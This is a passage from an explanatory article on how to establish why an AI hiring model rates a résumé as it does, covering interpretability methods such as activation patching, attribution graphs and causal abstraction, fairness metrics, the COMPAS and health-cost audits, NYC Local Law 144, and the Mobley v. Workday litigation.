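| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Total | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The model favors a 2. Setting the employment-gap concept to zero while holding the rest fixed would leave 1.2 for "2" and 1.7 for "3", so the model would favor a 3. We can conclude this because the concept is part of Steerling-8B's calculation. A probe couldn't support the same conclusion, because it only reads the activations and the model never uses its result.

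The guarantee covers only this last step. The layers below are still an ordinary neural network, so the table doesn't explain why the employment-gap concept was active. A woman's first name might have strengthened it. Deleting the gap from the résumé could also change other concepts, so the result could differ from setting this one to zero.

The exact sum doesn't guarantee accurate labels either. Guide Labs trained software to assign concepts to more than a trillion tokens of text, and any systematic mistakes in its labels could carry over to the model. The remainder can also contain information about sex, as can seemingly neutral concepts such as parental leave. So a zero contribution from a concept named "female applicant" wouldn't show that sex had no effect.

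So far, the concept layer appears to reduce performance only modestly. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the layer at many sizes, using amounts of computing power that varied about a thousandfold. The layer caused a small loss in efficiency that didn't grow with scale. It makes up 4% of the weights in Steerling-8B, which scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similarly sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects the difference in training as well as the concept layer, so the comparisons between models with and without the layer are better evidence of its effect. An employer who already uses an ordinary model would also have to replace it, because Guide Labs builds the concepts in during training.

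## Changing a model's internal states

The developer can test whether the rating depended on an internal pattern by changing that pattern and letting the model finish its computation. Because this is an intervention, it can support causal claims that reading the activations cannot.

### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the developer wants to know which component of the hiring model passes on the effect of the career gap. They prepare two versions of the résumé. The "clean" version has an ordinary job in place of the gap, and the "corrupted" version is the applicant's real résumé. To measure the outcome, they take the network's score for "3" minus its score for "2", before software turns these scores into probabilities. Then they run the model three times:

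1. They run it on the clean résumé and save the activations. The difference is 4, which makes a 3 about 55 times as likely as a 2.
2. They run it on the corrupted résumé. The difference is −2, which makes a 2 about seven times as likely as a 3.
3. They run it on the corrupted résumé again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual. The difference is now 1.

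*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), which applies patching to models that read both images and text, calls the size of the effect the recovery. It is the share of the distance between the first two runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5.

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Here the recovery is only 0.5, but that is enough to make a 3 more likely than a 2. "The patch changed the rating" and "the patch restored half the effect" would therefore both be accurate.

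The two inputs should differ only in the feature under study. If the job that fills the gap is in nursing, the patch might carry over nursing experience as well as the absence of a gap.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior. To test whether it is necessary, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends the reverse, copying corrupted activations into the clean run. Ablating the component is another way to test necessity. The two kinds of test can disagree, as this example with two components shows:

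| How the components work | Restore one in the corrupted run | Break one in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A 3 requires both | Still a 2 | Falls to a 2 |
| Either is enough for a 3 | Rises to a 3 | Still a 3 |

A developer who only breaks components will miss both causes in the second row, as in the example of the lamp with two switches, and one who only restores components will miss both in the first row.

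Restoring can also make a mechanism look smaller than it is. The 2024 guide gives an example in which a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace". Restoring that neuron alone brings back the behavior, because its value already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring the earlier components one at a time does not bring it back, although breaking each one shows that they were all necessary.

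### The replacement value

An ablation can replace the original activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input (resampling). Zero is simple, but a network may never produce a zero there in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that grade answers, therefore advises caution in interpreting results from zero ablation.

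In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) reports a case in which the choice of replacement reversed the conclusion. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most and set them to zero. The model's margin (its score for the correct answer minus its score for the alternative) fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for reworded and new questions, so the demonstration was successful by the usual standards.

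But when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question. The model needed that constant signal to answer well, but there was no sign that the signal contained anything about a particular country.

In the résumé case, zeroing some neurons might change the model's output of 2 even if those neurons respond identically to every résumé. Zeroing random neurons for comparison wouldn't reveal this, but replacing the original neurons' values with those from other applicants' résumés would.

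*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that even a realistic activation, taken from the clean run, may be incompatible with the rest of the corrupted run. It recommends looking for a pattern of results: patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler substitute for the circuit preserves it, and these results hold on examples the researchers didn't use to find the circuit.

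### Backup components

Ablation can also understate what a component does if a previously idle component compensates for the loss. Researchers call this the Hydra effect.

Suppose component A adds 3 points to the score for a 2, and component B adds nothing. When the developer switches A off, B starts to add 2.5 points, so the score falls by only 0.5. A looks unimportant, although it supplied all 3 points in the original run. If the developer switches A off while holding B at its original value, the score falls by the full 3 points. The first test measures how much the model depends on A, while the second measures what A contributed to this output, which is closer to what the applicant wants to know.

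Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, suspect that they ran into this effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to edit 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, to change its prediction. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits.

### Attribution graphs

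Patching is slow when the developer doesn't know where to look. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, a diagram that maps many steps of a computation at once.

A language model alternates between attention layers and blocks of neurons that process each token separately. The researchers train a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Whereas a sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations, a transcoder takes the input to a block of neurons and predicts the block's output, using a small number of active features that people can try to label. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can also contribute directly to the outputs of later blocks. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model.

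The replacement is imperfect. For a small 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (These were fairly hard prompts, which the original got right with less than 80% confidence.) To study one particular prompt, the researchers therefore copy the original's attention patterns and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output is wrong. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly, and a feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts:

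contribution of feature s to feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

If a feature receives 1.2 from one earlier feature, 0.5 from another and 0.3 from error terms, its total input is 2.0, and the 15% from error terms is unexplained. A graph of all the contributions can have up to millions of connections, and software prunes it to the most influential ones. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

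### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized the link between the two cities or first identified the state as Texas. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both explanations seemed to be partly right.

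A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by editing features in Claude itself. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength:

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give words that were not capitals.
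- Inhibiting "Texas" and activating "California" features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, made the model answer "Sacramento".

The last result is the strongest evidence. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state the researchers swapped in. However, the result covers only one prompt, and the edits were often stronger than anything in a normal run.

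Edits don't always have such predictable effects. When the model added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the features for the 9 should then have given a number ending in 2, from adding 6 and 6, but the answer was 91.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say even these examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

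Part of the remainder is in the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence from prompt to output that passes only through features. In one example graph the score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence passed through at least one error term. For an oddly spelled request to write malware, error terms made up nearly everything on the misspelled words, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

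The graphs also treated attention patterns as fixed, without explaining them. When the model correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that it had copied the "B" from the prompt, but not why it had attended to B instead of A or C. Graphs normally show only active features, so they miss cases in which a feature's inactivity matters. In the résumé case, a low rating might result from features for "strong candidate" staying inactive.

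The corrected replacement model matches the original's output by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by making equivalent edits to both. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers.

### Changes since 2025

In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to explain attention. An attention head compares features at one token with features at another, so the researchers split the head's score into contributions from pairs of features. In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on option B, and editing those features changed the model's choice. One drawback is that the extension uses autoencoders instead of transcoders, so contributions through the neurons are no longer simple sums.

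Outside groups can now build graphs for open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list public tools for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, offers a version of the Dallas graph that includes attention. Another approach is to simplify the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that leaves GPT-2 with far fewer attention connections. After this training, one-sixteenth as many token pairs accounted for 90% of the attention contributions in a graph. However, such a graph explains the altered model, not the original that an employer may already have used.

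Progress on the transcoders has been slower. A new design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised the replacement score by only 0.04 over a comparable one. Other work questions whether transcoders find the right parts. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), keeping only a layer's most active neurons, with a small trained correction, reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. The paper also examined 13 public transcoders and found that around half of the features active in late layers closely matched single neurons. The remaining features varied more from one training run to the next, so a developer who finds a "career gap" feature that matches no neuron should check whether it also appears in a second transcoder.

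*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, cross-layer transcoders turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. Training them to use few features encouraged this. If the same thing happened with Claude, some of the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin could be an artifact. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because swapping in California changed the real model's output.

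### Testing a proposed algorithm

In causal abstraction, a researcher starts with a proposed explanation and tests it against the network, rather than studying the network to find one, as with patching and attribution graphs. The researcher proposes an algorithm, maps each of its variables to some of the network's activations, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

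Suppose the proposed algorithm for the hiring model has two variables, G for a long career gap and L for a missing license. It gives a 2 if either is true and a 3 otherwise. The researcher picks two résumés:

1. The first has no gap and includes the license, so the algorithm gives a 3. The second has a gap.
2. In the algorithm, the researcher sets G to its value for the second résumé. The result is now a 2.
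3. In the network, the researcher runs the first résumé but copies in the activations mapped to G from the run on the second.
4. If the network also gives a 2, the swap counts as a match.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matches over many such swaps, so 92 matches in 100 swaps gives 0.92. Unlike the but-for test, this test can handle overdetermination. For an applicant with both flaws, the algorithm predicts that removing the gap alone will change nothing, and the test can check whether this holds for the network.

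A high score should be compared with a baseline, however. If each flaw is independently present half the time, the algorithm outputs 2 in three quarters of cases, so a broken network that always output 2 would score 0.75.

### Perfect scores for rival explanations

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. XOR, for example, has at least two natural algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both are. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues studied a tiny XOR network that perfectly matched both of the algorithms they tried.

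They also searched many other small networks, trained to compute various logical functions, for algorithms and circuits. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings from an algorithm to the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping. None had exactly one reading of a circuit, even though they counted only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either.

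When choosing a mapping, researchers usually assume that a variable corresponds to a direction in the activations, but a network might store it in a more complicated form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows, however, that allowing any mapping makes the test uninformative, because almost any algorithm can then be aligned with a network. For example, if a layer's activations still contain everything in the résumé, a sufficiently flexible mapping could decode the résumé, compute G itself, and write back the activations of another résumé that gets the required rating. The swap would then succeed even if the network had never computed G.

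The paper reports accuracies above 80% with such mappings on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also reports that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the mapping is therefore informative, and researchers should report it along with the accuracy.

### Neuron groups in language models

Yavuz also tested whether explanations are unique in pretrained language models, starting from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons made little difference. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons must be removed to produce such an effect, and whether removing different ones would work as well.

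The study used three smaller models, with about 1 to 1.7 billion weights, and questions that require two steps. For example, to name the killer of the main character's father in *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba first and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). This made the model favor the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

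A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, occurring in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this exploratory, having chosen the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Simple arithmetic could explain much of it. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. Overcoming a margin of 2.5 then takes three neurons, so the group contains four separate sets that would each be enough. Overcoming a margin of 6.5 takes seven, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap. A confident answer may therefore appear to have a unique mechanism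 only because the researcher selected a small group.

Copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin, so part of the intervention's effect came from disrupting the correct answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whole circuits. For several tasks, it found circuits in language models that barely overlapped, though each was accurate, small and complete. One circuit had only three connections, and even those were dispensable.

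### What researchers can still claim

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* found circuits that each affect the behavior, and it proposes treating them as competing mechanisms that can do the same job. It does not conclude that circuits are meaningless, but calling any one of those it found *the* mechanism goes too far.

Joshi and colleagues would have researchers claim only what holds in every explanation that fits the evidence. If every circuit that reproduces the 2 depends on activations that respond to the career gap, the developer can say that the gap acted through them, and leave open how the model combined it with the missing license. Sometimes little will survive this rule. In nine of Yavuz's high-margin cases, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron, but that doesn't mean that one neuron belonged to them all. (Three sets, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, overlap in pairs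 and have nothing in common.)

Researchers can also rule out explanations by adding constraints. They can allow only simple mappings, or they can require themselves to account for every part of the network and show that the parts an explanation leaves out don't matter. These constraints need their own justification. Allowing only linear mappings rules out the trick with the decoded résumé, but it would also rule out the correct algorithm if the network stored G in a nonlinear form.

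Others judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues report that critics of the method objected that an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, which the model wasn't using. Defenders replied that they could still use the method's explanations to predict and change the model's behavior. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to reduce bias in a hiring model, provided the edit also works on new résumés. It doesn't tell the applicant why the model gave a 2, because an edit that works through a dormant pathway only shows how the model could have given a 3.

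## Fairness audits of outcomes

An auditor can check whether a hiring model rates women lower than men by comparing recorded outcomes for many applicants, without editing inputs or seeing the model's weights. An explanation of one applicant's rating can't show this. The comparison shows only an association between group and outcome, but under US law that can be enough to require an employer to justify using the model.

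### Selection rates, errors and calibration

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the employer interviews everyone rated at least 4, and this includes 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

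The ratio does not reflect sample size. Selecting 10 of 25 men and 6 of 25 women also gives 0.6, but if men and women had the same chance of being selected, a gap that large would occur roughly a quarter of the time. With 100 of each, it would occur about 2% of the time.

Other measures also require knowing who would have done the job well:

- Error rates are equal if the model makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The false-positive rate is the share of unsuitable people it selects, and the false-negative rate is the share of suitable people it rejects.
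- A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score turn out equally well on average, whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, the share of selected people who turn out to be suitable.

### Three ways to get a ratio of 0.6

Suppose 40 men and 40 women would reach a 4 on their qualifications alone. If the scoring instructions include a one-point deduction for being a woman, and 16 of the women fall below 4 as a result, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio is also 0.6 if the model instead takes a point off for career gaps, which 16 of the women and none of the men have. A career gap is then a proxy for sex, meaning an input that carries information about sex without naming it.

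The ratio can also be 0.6 when the model marks nobody down. Suppose the 200 people applied for two different jobs:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse supervisor | 30 of 50 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Office manager | 10 of 50 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both | 40 of 100 (40%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

Men and women have the same chance of getting each job, but most women applied for the one that is harder to get. Splitting the figures by job shows this. The split wouldn't distinguish a penalty for women from a penalty for career gaps. Telling those apart takes an experiment, such as changing only the name on a résumé.

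*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) cites a real case of this kind. Graduate admissions at Berkeley seemed biased against women, but women had disproportionately applied to departments with lower acceptance rates. The paper describes this as confounding rather than discrimination, but by its own definitions the pattern looks more like an indirect effect, since an applicant's sex may influence the choice of department and so admission. In the table above, sex could have a total effect of 16 percentage points on selection, all of it through the choice of job, and a direct effect of zero. Whether the indirect effect is unfair depends on why women chose the office job. If the employer advertised the warehouse job only to men, the employer might be at fault even though the model was not.

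### Why the measures conflict

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that links error rates to precision. In each group,

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall,

where p is the base rate, the share of the group that is suitable, and recall is the share of suitable people the model selects. The formula only counts people. Multiplying p by recall gives the suitable people selected, the middle fraction gives the number of unsuitable people selected for each of them, and dividing by 1 − p turns this into a share of all unsuitable people.

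Suppose precision and recall are both 0.8 in two groups of 100, but the base rates are 50% and 20%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable people selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable people | 50 | 80 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 10 | 4 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

No adjustment can equalize the false-positive rates while keeping both groups' precision and recall at 80%. If the developer lowered group A's false-positive rate to 5% and kept its recall at 80%, its precision would rise to 94%, compared with 80% for group B. Precision, recall and false-positive rates can all match between groups only if the base rates are equal or in special cases, such as a model that makes no mistakes.

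### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was responding to an argument about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, published an audit of scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 47.7% of white defendants.

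Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score meant much the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures are correct, and most of the conflict between them follows from the groups' different reoffending rates. About 51% of the Black defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. If COMPAS had had its overall precision (62%) and recall (65%) in both groups, its false-positive rates would still have been about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

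That explains the gap in error rates but not the gap in base rates. "Reoffended" here means that the police recorded a new offense, so heavier policing of Black neighborhoods could raise the base rate even if behavior were the same. The error rates also don't show how COMPAS arrived at its scores. Race was not one of its inputs, but an audit of outcomes can't show whether other inputs acted as proxies for it.

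### One threshold for everyone

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues used the Broward County data in 2017 to show that applying one cut-off to everyone can produce unequal error rates. Suppose the hiring model correctly estimates each applicant's chance of doing well, which is either 80% or 20%. The chance is 80% for 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The employer interviews everyone with a chance above 50%.

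This selects 60 men and 20 women, an impact ratio of 0.33. The model rejects 8 of the 56 men who would do well (14%) and 16 of the 32 women who would (50%). The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for both groups, yet a suitable woman is more than three times as likely as a suitable man to be rejected, because half of the suitable women are among the 80 women with low scores, which don't distinguish them from the rest.

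A model can apply the same cut-off to everyone and still be unfair, because a calibrated score can leave out information. If the model didn't use a certificate that many of those 80 women hold, it could give them all a 20% chance and be right on average. Using the certificate might move the strongest of them above the cut-off.

### People with no recorded outcome

In that example we know how every applicant would have performed, but a real employer sees only how the people it hires perform. Suppose it hires the 40 men and 24 women from the first example, and 30 of the men and 18 of the women do well. Precision is 75% for both sexes, so the audit looks reassuring.

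If 10 of the 60 rejected men would also have done well, recall for men is 75%. If 6 of the 76 rejected women would have done well, recall for women is also 75%, but if 42 would have, it is 30%. The employer's records are identical in both cases, so they can't show which is true, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help. The employer could find out by interviewing and hiring some low-rated applicants at random.

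The problem gets worse if the employer trains its next model on these records. They leave out the women who were rejected, so the new model can't learn that some of them were strong candidates. Criminal justice data has a similar gap, because people in jail have little chance to commit the new offenses that an auditor counts.

### When cost stood in for illness

An outcome can also be fully recorded but measure the wrong thing. In a 2019 *Science* paper, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan audited a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from specially trained nurses. They had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

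Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. In this group, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of the group, and the researchers estimated that this share would have been 46.5% without the disparity. They calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick.

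The algorithm did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues could look for the cause of the racial disparity because, unlike most outside auditors, they had the inputs, the scores, independent health records and the training target, which was the patient's medical costs. The score was well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and the hospital was using the score to find illness.

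To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same patients with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers changed the training target and kept the rest of the data fixed, so the results support the claim that the choice of target caused much of the disparity.

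The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A revised score that predicted both health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The revision does not explain why spending differed, but the researchers suggest barriers to getting care and less trust in doctors among the possible reasons.

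A comparable mistake in the résumé case would be training the model to predict how long someone stays in a job when the employer wants to know how well they do it. If women left more often because the company refused them part-time work, the model could predict tenure accurately for both sexes and still underrate capable women.

### Local Law 144 in New York City

New York City has required a simple version of the outcome audit since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds a ratio of 0.3.

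For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity at the employer's own cut-off. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0, even if 40 of 100 men and only 24 of 100 women reach the score of 4 required for an interview. An audit can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. As with the two jobs above, the combined figure may reflect which employers each group applied to.

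The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit may not use a covered tool or may have decided that its tool isn't covered.

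Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for enforcement, which had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

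### Disparate impact

Under US employment law, courts can act on a disparity before anyone knows how it arose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. The requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the workers did not have to prove that the company intended this. This type of case is called a disparate impact claim.

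Unlike a scientific explanation, the rule is meant to remove unnecessary barriers, whatever the employer's motives. It places part of the burden of explanation on the employer, which chose the practice. Under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, a plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

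Because of the word "causes", the plaintiff must still show that using the practice produced the gap, but not how the practice works internally. The plaintiff must normally also identify which element of the hiring process is responsible. If the elements can't be separated for analysis, Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice. A plaintiff could therefore challenge the hiring model as a whole without proving that it penalizes career gaps. That claim would fail in the two-jobs example, because the model selects men and women at the same rate for each job.

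Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from this area. An April 2025 executive order directed them to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not repeal the statute, and private plaintiffs continue to sue.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched of these suits is the bias case against Workday, which makes hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, finding, according to Proskauer, that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice.

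In July 2024 the court let the disparate-impact claims in his amended complaint proceed, citing his "zero percent success rate" at passing Workday's screening and his allegations of bias in the tools, as described in Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. This made the claim plausible, but no one can tell from a hundred rejections of one man whether his race, his age or his qualifications caused them. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination for lack of specific facts.

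The court also had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) considers a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. If only employers could be liable, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The judge therefore accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have served as a proxy for his race (Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). Another plaintiff alleges that such tools can treat medical leave as a sign of poor health. In June 2026, the court allowed that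 claim to proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

Employers' own settings make it harder to tell what caused a disparity. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the court compared an employer's chosen filters to a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by birthdate, for which the software vendor isn't responsible. In May 2025, the court let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, but only for applicants whom Workday's own AI features had processed. It postponed deciding whether any disparity came from those features or from employers' preferences.

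The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data to answer this. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant records (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A July ruling again denied the plaintiffs those records, because Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing customers' accounts. Workday also argued that federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the court disagreed and in July refused to let the company appeal immediately.

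The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments:

- For most of the 15,000, no evidence shows that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them at all.
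- The plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

The last argument resembles Binkyte and colleagues' proposed test of whether a group would have fared differently without the algorithm. They compare the effect of a protected attribute on past human decisions with its effect on the algorithm's decisions. If sex caused a gap of 9 percentage points between the rates at which recruiters selected men and women, and causes a gap of 16 points in the model's selections, the model has added 7 points.

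Workday's comparison is much weaker than this. People generally join such a case because employers turned them down, so we would expect them to report rejection or silence whether or not the feature was on. A useful comparison would also include applicants who were hired, with their ages, both at employers that had the feature on and at those that had it off. It would also need to account for other differences among the employers and among their applicants.

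The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. It will hear both the class request and Workday's motion on March 9, 2027.

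## Paired tests for discrimination

To tell a penalty for women from a penalty for career gaps, an auditor can submit the same résumé twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's. Researchers call this a correspondence audit. Most recent ones follow a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

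### Why the design supports a causal claim

In ordinary hiring records, applicants with different names also differ in education, experience and much else. A correspondence audit is an intervention because the auditor chooses the name. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice would probably notice, so audits of human employers usually assign names at random to different résumés and compare averages. A language model normally has no memory of earlier requests, so the auditor can give it the same text with only the name changed.

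Suppose the employer in the résumé case runs the applicant's résumé 100 times as "Emily" and 100 times as "Greg", and the average rating is 2.1 for Emily and 2.4 for Greg. If that difference is larger than chance would produce, the name caused it. To attribute it to sex, the employer would have to try many names, since the model might react to something else about "Greg". The result also applies only to this model, these instructions and this résumé, and a different job description might change it.

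### Callbacks from fourteen models

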